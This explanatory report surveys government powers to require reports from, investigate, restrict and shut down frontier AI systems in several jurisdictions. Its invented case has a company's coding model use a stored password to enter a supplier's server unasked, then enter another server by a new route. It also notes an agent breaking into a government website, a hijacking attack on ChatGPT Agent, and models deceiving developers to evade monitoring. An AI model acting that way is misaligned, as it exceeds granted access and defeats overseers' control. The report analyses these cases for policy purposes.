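# Government Oversight of Advanced AI: Reporting, Investigation and Shutdown Powers

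## The bodies that oversee advanced AI and the powers they may hold

Governments oversee advanced AI by monitoring the companies that build the most capable systems and intervening when a system looks dangerous. For several years, this oversight relied mostly on promises from the companies. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a survey for the news site ZDNet Korea, describes a shift from self-management to legal duty. The European Union, California and South Korea already require large developers to manage risks or disclose how they do so. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents. Australia announced in November 2026 that it will legislate for a dedicated regulator.

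Lawmakers mostly agree about which AI systems worry them, but they disagree about whether officials should be able to ask for reports, investigate, impose limits or order a shutdown.

### Why frontier models get separate rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Because that definition is too fluid to enforce, laws use a stand-in, usually the amount of computation used in training, sometimes combined with the developer's size. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. South Korea's rules cover a system only if its training exceeds 10²⁶ operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and its risks threaten broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. In the law review article *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) found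 that no Korean model and only a few American ones exceeded the computation threshold, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. The Korean safety duty therefore seems to have applied only to foreign companies at first.

Ordinary software gets no such treatment. A payroll program does one job, and its programmers wrote the rules it follows. Developers train a frontier model on a vast body of data and then test it to find out what it can do, so they can miss things. Many services also run on the same model, so one fault can appear in all of them; 김 gives this as the EU's reason for managing risk from the development stage onward. Newer models also run programs and operate tools, sometimes on somebody else's computers. The Australian government said that OpenAI notified it in September 2026 that an AI agent (a model that carries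 out tasks on its own) had broken into a government website. The government judged that it had received too little information.

Regulators normally learn from a record of past harm, but for advanced AI that record is short and quickly goes out of date. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because officials may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. AI companies hold most of the evidence that would settle the matter, so arguments about oversight often become arguments about access to information.

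### Four powers and one invented case

Reporting is the mildest power. It requires a developer to send the authority an incident report by a deadline after a defined kind of harm or failure. Investigation power lets officials demand documents, interview staff or test the model. Conditional operation lets the developer keep running the system within limits, such as serving only vetted users, disabling some functions or adding monitoring. A shutdown order requires the developer to stop running the system.

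Suppose a company called Northfield sells a model that writes and runs code for business customers. One Monday its engineers discover that a copy of the model, while working on a customer's payroll, found a stored password and used it to enter a supplier's server without being asked to. Northfield has 72 hours by law to report the incident, and on Wednesday it files a two-page report, from which the regulator learns only what Northfield chose to include.

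Northfield cannot explain why the model used the password, so the regulator opens an investigation. It demands the logs, interviews two engineers and has its own staff run the model through the payroll task 200 times. The model searches for passwords in six of those runs. That rate warrants action but perhaps not cutting off every customer, so the regulator lets Northfield continue under conditions. The company must disable the model's access to stored passwords, restrict the product to vetted customers and hand over monitoring data each week. Three weeks later, the data show the model entering another server by a different route. The regulator orders a shutdown because the conditions have failed and it has no better ones to offer.

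Officials do not have to take these steps in order. If the first incident had knocked out a hospital's records, a sensible regulator would order the stop that afternoon and investigate later. But officials need the power to take every step. A body that could receive reports and order shutdowns but not investigate would have to choose between ignoring Northfield and closing it based only on Northfield's own two-page report. A body that could investigate but not impose conditions would have better information but face a similar choice.

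### What a stop applies to

"Shut it down" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about shutdown powers often have different ones in mind.

An order against training would prevent Northfield from finishing its next model but leave the current one in service. An order against internal use would stop Northfield's own engineers from working with a model, whether or not it has been released. A company may use a strong model for months before release, and a model with access to the company's network can cause harm there. An order against release would keep the model from new customers. For example, South Korea's data protection authority announced a temporary suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek in February 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* recounts. Such a suspension does not affect copies already on people's phones.

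An order against running copies of the model is the broadest. It would cover copies on Northfield's servers, on its customers' servers and, if Northfield had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), on machines that nobody has a list of. The regulator needs this kind of order in the Northfield case, at least for customers' copies, because a ban on release would not stop existing customers from running theirs.

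### Supervisor, testing institute, accident investigator

An oversight body, or supervisor, has a legal mandate, so a developer must answer it and faces consequences for refusing. A testing institute evaluates models with the developer's consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a testing institute. In May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

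CAISI gets unusual access because developers consent to its testing. They often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can see the models' underlying capabilities, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. But a bad finding leads to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". An institute in this position could have found Northfield's six bad runs, possibly before any customer did, but it could not have imposed the conditions.

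An accident investigator has the narrower job of establishing why a failure happened and recommending changes. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, can ground aircraft. The usual arguments for this split are that engineers speak more freely to someone who cannot fine them, and that a supervisor who allowed a product to operate may be a poor judge of that decision. But a separate investigator for AI would have to compete with the supervisor for the few people who know how to examine a frontier model.

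### The main bodies in December 2026

The seven bodies in the table range from the EU AI Office, which acts for the European Commission, to institutes with no legal powers over developers, and none is an accident investigator in that sense. The EU's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under the state's frontier AI law, and the attorney general goes to court over violations.

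China has no single AI law. Its Cyberspace Administration regulates AI through rules for particular applications, several of which Park lists. The most relevant here are the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which cover services offered to the public but not in-house development. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials may carry out inspections, and may suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a fault or the case is serious.

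| Body | Demand reports? | Test a model? | Set conditions? | Stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes: serious incidents, and documents on request | Yes | Yes: it can require measures to reduce risk | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market; no express power to halt training |
| US CAISI | No | By agreement only | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | By agreement only | No | No |
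| California Office of Emergency Services | Yes: incidents, and summaries of risk from internal use | No | No | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes: assessments, filings and explanations | It can inspect, and providers must give technical help | Yes: assessment and filing for many public services | It can suspend a public service |
| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | Yes: results of safety measures, and data during an investigation | It can inspect premises and records | It can order corrections after a violation | It can order a company to halt a violation |
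| Japan: AI Strategic Headquarters | It can ask for cooperation, with no penalty for refusal | No | No: the government gives guidance and advice | No |

The powers in the last column are narrower than they appear. The European and Chinese powers apply to a product on the market or a service offered to the public, and neither set expressly allows an official to interrupt a training run or forbid a company to use its own model.

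### South Korea: broad powers, a small fine and a grace period

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires the developer of a system above the threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The article sets no deadline in hours for reporting an accident to the ministry, whereas New York's law will set one.

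If the ministry suspects a breach, Article 40 allows it to enter a company's premises and compel the company to hand over data. It is less clear what the ministry may do next. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes a power to suspend a service that threatens safety. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a narrower power to order a halt to non-compliant practices once officials have confirmed a violation, and Park likewise treats corrective and suspension orders as a response to non-compliance. The difference would decide the Northfield case. On the narrower reading, which fits the structure of the Act better, a company that had assessed its risks, set up its monitoring and filed its results might have broken no rule, in which case the ministry could not order it to stop.

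The penalties are light. Administrative fines are capped at 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), even for a company that defies a corrective order. The US International Trade Administration also describes a grace period of at least a year during which the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. As a result, the powers in the table have mostly gone unused through 2026.

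A foreign developer with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if its total revenue exceeds one trillion won, its AI revenue exceeds ten billion won, or its service averages a million Korean users a day. The representative answers the ministry's questions and files the safety results. Park notes that in 2025 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, asked the South Korean government to clarify how the investigation powers would work and not to require outside certification.

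Some Korean legislators think the Act leaves a gap in how it covers the highest-risk models. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between late June and early August 2026. One, from the People Power Party's Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could gravely endanger national security or public safety. This would be closer to a power over the model itself that applies whether or not the developer has broken a rule.

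### Japan: cooperation without penalties

Japan chose a different kind of law, one that emphasizes promoting research and development. The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), published in the government's English version by Japanese Law Translation, creates an AI Strategic Headquarters in the Cabinet to draft a national plan and coordinate policy. The Prime Minister chairs it, and all the other ministers are members. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and gives companies guidance, advice and information. Under Article 7, businesses "must cooperate" with government measures.

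Under Japan's AI Act, the Headquarters may request documents and explanations from ministries and other public bodies. When it finds a "particularly necessary" reason, it may also ask anyone else, including a private developer, to cooperate. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, confirms that the Act prescribes no penalties for a business that does not cooperate. The guide adds that the government may publicly disclose relevant information, which makes publicity the strongest tool available under this law.

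The Prime Minister chairs the Headquarters, so its requests carry weight with a company that hopes to do business in Japan. The Act also obliges the government to review the law as circumstances change. Japan's approach should therefore not be read as indifference, but Northfield could decline every request the Headquarters made if it were willing to accept the embarrassment.

### Five views of how much power is enough

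Supporters of voluntary review argue that agreed testing and existing laws can manage the risk without locking in premature rules. Advocates of mandatory disclosure want the law to require developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents, with qualified outsiders checking the claims. Others favour a supervisor with graded powers, like the EU AI Office, which can move from asking questions to imposing restrictions as the evidence builds. Proponents of prior approval would require developers to get permission before training, using or releasing a frontier model. Supporters of an emergency shutdown power mainly want an official to be able to order a dangerous system shut down at short notice.

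Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether incident reports and investigations uncover the truth before the harm spreads, and whether anyone could carry out a shutdown order against copies on thousands of machines. Another is whether officials would recognise a new danger if a developer changed a system's architecture (how its parts are arranged, how it computes and what it remembers) and had no duty to tell them. People also disagree about how much evidence should be required to restrict a system, and how much more to stop it. If somebody must have the power to order a shutdown, there is also the question of who that should be and who can overrule them.

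## The case for voluntary review and existing law

Supporters of voluntary review start from the fact that the engineers who build a frontier model understand it better than any official will. A developer that trusts the government may hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, as developers often do for CAISI, but one that fears a regulator will let its lawyers decide what to share, which will probably be the legal minimum.

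Supporters also expect rules written now to become outdated. Lawmakers in the European Union and South Korea set thresholds based on training computation, and a more efficient training method could produce an equally dangerous model that falls below them. Officials can revise a test much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Supporters add that many of the harms people fear are already illegal. Breaking into a hospital's computers, for example, is a crime whether a person does it directly or tells an AI agent to do it.

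Some writers conclude that governments should regulate AI sector by sector. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has long argued that existing agencies and courts should deal with AI where it causes harm before governments create a new regulator for the technology itself. The British government's 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* similarly left AI to the existing regulators in each field. A bank supervisor already knows what fraud looks like and can punish it without understanding how a model works. But bank and hospital regulators do not monitor how a developer's own engineers use a model before its release. Voluntary testing is meant to fill part of that gap.

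David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, is among the most prominent advocates of this view, and has since called a mandatory testing plan proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture". Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The Washington Times (2026) also attributed opposition to Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order. Trump said he postponed it because America was ahead of China and he did not want to get "in the way of that lead" (PBS News, *Trump signs executive order*). The draft order was itself voluntary, so people who prefer cooperation to regulation disagree about how much cooperation to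 ask for.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed a scaled-back version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

The process starts with a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Hacking ability is the only measure, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the order, however much computation went into training it.

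A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may, under the order, give officials access for up to 30 days before the day it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that the developer and the government choose together and that get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. News reports usually describe the period as 30 days before release, but the public may get the model later than the partners do.

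The May draft allowed a window of up to 90 days, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Companies reportedly worried that a long wait would delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied governments that run their own safety tests.

The order assigns the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. They must consult the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST. CAISI, though part of NIST, does not appear in the text. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the arrangement as voluntary in form but with "significant institutional architecture" behind it.

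Nothing in this section of the order "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for models. The clause gives officials no new power to license, but it doesn't remove any power they hold under other laws, and the order's general provisions leave those powers intact. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats the clause as a ban on licensing, which is stronger than its wording supports. In the same month as the order, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

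The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under the order alone if officials kept its model for 40 days. Neither training nor internal use triggers the review window. The 30 days count back from a release date, which a company would never set for a dangerous model that only its own engineers used.

The order relies on existing criminal law to deal with harm after release. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases under the identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud statutes against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. This approach suits a criminal who uses an AI agent to attack a bank, but it suits the Northfield case badly because the main federal statute on computer intrusion punishes intentional access, and nobody at Northfield intended the model to enter the supplier's server. The supplier could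 sue Northfield for negligence, and defenders of existing law can fairly say that the prospect of damages makes companies careful. But a lawsuit could take years, and the model might enter other servers in the meantime.

### The August framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework with developers. A White House official said they had met the deadline, but the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). White House staff went through it with industry on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies involved (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Only participants would receive the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*,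 2026), and the order does not require publication.

CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had still not published its testing framework. The framework remained unpublished in early November. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

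The small news site Bot Mutiny summarised the government's letter of 30 October in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

Another 28 of the records are unread, but the government's index describes them as messages to AI companies that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials drew the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the government. The messages are dated between 25 June and 17 September, so officials were clearing customers about five weeks before they finished the framework.

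Critics, including Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, call this licensing in practice. Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get them. The index supports the claim about customers, at least during the early-access period. It is much weaker evidence for the claim about releases, since a list of approved early users does not show that officials have ever told a company to hold a model back. Defenders can also point out that the order provides for joint selection of partners and that a company may stay out of the arrangement.

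### What CAISI and the UK institute do by agreement

Voluntary testing has led to security fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws, previously unknown to the company, in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer session it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

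The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering changes. These are good results, and an adversarial inspection might not have produced them so quickly. However, OpenAI described repairs to its products and mentioned no delay to a launch. The cases show that a company will fix a well-defined, easily fixed fault when somebody points it out, but they are weaker evidence that it would spend months fixing one while a competitor released its own model.

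CAISI's position is also insecure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explained in July 2026 that CAISI's duties, including managing agreements with developers, have no basis in statute. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described concerns about the centre's independence. Supporters of voluntary review value its flexibility, but that flexibility also lets the next administration quickly abandon the arrangements. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

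Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the American framework, and Conner lists this among the questions that remain unanswered because of secrecy. If none qualifies, an American company could find it harder to give the UK institute a model before release, even if both wanted the test.

### When a company declines

A developer can avoid review by not requesting it. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, another law firm's guide, finds no penalty for opting out and no authority to delay or block a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

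Defenders reply that companies have a financial reason not to refuse. Fenwick notes that the federal government is a significant customer for many of these systems, so companies may feel considerable pressure to agree to a "voluntary" review. A company that hopes to sell to the armed forces has good reason to let the NSA look at its model first. The Congressional Research Service thinks participants could face probing questions about architecture and training data, which may lead them to reveal more than they expected.

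This pressure is real, but it works best on large American companies that want government contracts, and those companies were already the most likely to cooperate. A developer that gives its model's weights away, or one based in China, has less to lose by refusing. Defenders have a better argument about laboratories in China, because an American statute would also be hard to enforce against them and might slow down only the companies that obey it. That argument does not apply to an American company that declines, because Congress could require it to submit to testing.

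Pointing to the pressure behind a voluntary system is also an awkward way to defend it. If companies take part because they fear losing contracts, officials have much of a regulator's leverage without published rules or a clear route of appeal.

### What the public can learn

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Office of Senator Budd, an ally of the administration, praised the centre in its *CAISI Letter* (2026) as a trusted resource for American laboratories and for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. Results for American models were harder to find even before the pause. The Congressional Research Service observes that NIST's earlier agreements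 with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

The government argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security. A detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out would help attackers, and companies might stop sharing customer lists if those lists became public. These are persuasive reasons to keep test results and commercial records secret, but less persuasive reasons to withhold the rules of the process. Officials could presumably publish how long a review lasts, who conducts it and how a company can dispute a finding without describing any weaknesses. The government also claims that the framework is protected as part of its internal deliberations and by legal privilege, but these grounds have little to do with preventing attacks.

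Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company cannot prepare for a test whose terms only its larger rivals have read. Defenders of voluntary review can answer that the company has no legal duty to prepare, but it may still lose business if its customers come to expect government approval.

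Confidential testing before release also does not address what happens afterwards. In the Northfield case, the NSA could have tested the model for a month and found nothing, and the order would still not have required the company to tell anyone about the break-in. At a panel on recent cases of AI agents escaping their limits, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, with the ability to investigate serious incidents.

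## The case for mandatory disclosure with independent verification

Advocates of mandatory disclosure agree with supporters of voluntary review that officials do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules for frontier models, and that the companies know more than anyone else. The advocates see this as a reason to require companies to share what they know and to have someone else check it, since a company can leave a voluntary arrangement just when its information matters most.

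In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues answer the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late, with a first law designed to produce evidence. Companies, which hold much of the expertise, would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies would check the claims, and legislators would use the results to write better laws. A badly designed disclosure rule should also do less harm than a badly designed safety standard, because it wastes paperwork, while the standard could have every developer building to the wrong test.

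The slogan for this approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom convened the group that wrote it after he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom objected to the bill because it set stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether companies deployed it in high-risk settings. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a weaker bill that requires neither audits nor a kill switch.

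The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step. Some of the report's contributors now work for organisations with a stake in the law. One is at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another is at Anthropic. A member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

### What SB 53 makes companies publish

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Most of the statute's duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

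A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights from theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the danger that a model gets around the company's oversight.

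"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

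The law does not say how good the framework has to be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis prepared for legislators, describes a "very light-touch approach" under which developers explain whether and how they manage these risks. Suppose Northfield were a large developer and its framework promised to cut off a model's access to passwords after any break-in. If it then left the access on, the attorney general could sue. If the framework promised only to "consider appropriate measures", Northfield could consider them, leave the access on and still comply. Because the law makes a company's promises binding, it gives the company a reason to promise less. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

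When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Smaller frontier developers publish a simpler report that covers things such as the model's intended uses.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

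Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. The statute lists four kinds:

1. Somebody without authorisation gets into the model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk, as defined above, comes to pass and does harm.
3. There is a "loss of control of a frontier model", and somebody dies or is hurt because of it.
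4. A model "uses deceptive techniques" on its own developer to get around the company's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three items apply only after someone has been hurt or, under the second, after damage on an enormous scale. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under the first item until someone was harmed. Only the fourth item covers near misses, and only when the model deceives its own developer.

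Legislators made this choice late. According to the committee's analysis, they narrowed several categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", one of a series of changes made to address opposition. The narrowing is reasonable in one respect, because engineers often find odd behaviour in their models, and an emergency office that received every instance might miss the one that mattered. But it also means that a company doesn't have to report under the first three items until after the harm has happened.

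The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents, so it does not cover near misses that the four definitions exclude.

The report can be brief. The state's form must ask for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It must also ask whether the incident involved internal use. A company that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public may also file reports. The office must review what developers send, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand logs or test the model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law,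 and the public will see only an anonymized annual summary, starting in January 2027.

### Internal use, whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 covers models that a company has not released, while the federal review window of June 2026 opens only when a company plans a release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. But the company produces both the assessment and the summary, and officials receive the summary in confidence. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

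Information can also come from employees. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety from a catastrophic risk. California already protected workers who reported lawbreaking. The new protection also covers reports of dangers that break no law, which is valuable because the law contains so few safety rules. If a worker shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

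The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. A salesperson at Northfield who saw the break-in on a customer's screen would have to rely on the older law.

The maximum penalty is a million dollars per violation, down from ten million in an earlier draft, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, the maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section applies only to large ones, so a smaller developer that fails to report faces no fine under the act.

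### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) because it required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that version, the state could have acted against a reckless release even if the company had followed its own published plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The clearest remaining difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York also put an AI office inside its Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

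Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, largely copies California's law but requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois act. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how the Illinois audits work. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how well its internal controls work. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary.

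Independent auditing partly addresses the worry that companies will overstate their safety work. But the auditor checks compliance with a law that lets each company write its own framework. An auditor could therefore confirm that Northfield ran every test it had promised without assessing whether those tests would have caught the password search.

### Who may call themselves an AI auditor

California legislators have tried several times to require AI audits. An early version of SB 53 would have made them compulsory from 2030, and a 2026 committee analysis lists other bills that lost similar clauses in the legislature. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce had argued that the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed standards and no one to discipline bad auditors. Two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 are meant to establish the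 profession before any audit requirement.

SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an "independent verification organization", which the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must write the criteria by 1 January 2028, including rules on conflicts of interest and on when to suspend an organisation. Developers don't have to hire one, but a cautious company may want to. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

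AB 1405 covers auditors more broadly. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws must register first. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take part in audits where a financial or business tie would impair their judgment. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

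In July, SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards for AI systems, but legislators removed the commission on 24 August. The Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed the cut but still opposed the bill, arguing that California was designating auditors before deciding which systems needed auditing or what an audit should measure. It also pointed out that the law sets no minimum experience for applicants and does not require independent validation of their methods. A state designation could therefore lend credibility to a weak auditor. OpenAI, a member of the alliance, supported both laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

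The alliance is right that the sequence is odd, but the trade groups had earlier complained that no auditors existed to carry out a mandate. If a legislature must wait for auditors before requiring audits, and must require audits before recognising auditors, it will never have either. The timetable is harder to defend, since the registry opens more than two years after the signing.

Paying for audits is another difficulty. Under SB 813, an auditor may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as financial auditors do, so long as the payment does not depend on the result. Examining a frontier model also takes a lot of computing power. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI to investigate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that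 involved OpenAI's models. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Even if an investigator in that position is honest, the company under investigation can decide how much investigating gets done. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would help reduce this dependence.

### The FRONTIER Act and the states

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would make verification compulsory for the largest companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill followed a June draft that would have required audits twice a year. That draft would also have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes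 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Very large frontier developers would have to undergo continuing assessment by verification organisations that the government licenses. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a tracker's summary, a firm counts as very large at five billion dollars of revenue. The verifier would judge whether a developer's framework, if followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. That is much harder to judge than what Illinois asks of its auditors, and a framework that only vaguely promises to consider appropriate measures ought to fail. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing technical standards into the statute because verifiers can change their methods as models change. However, private organisations would make judgments that a regulator usually makes, and a developer might shop around for a lenient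 verifier. How well the system worked would depend heavily on how readily the government revoked licences.

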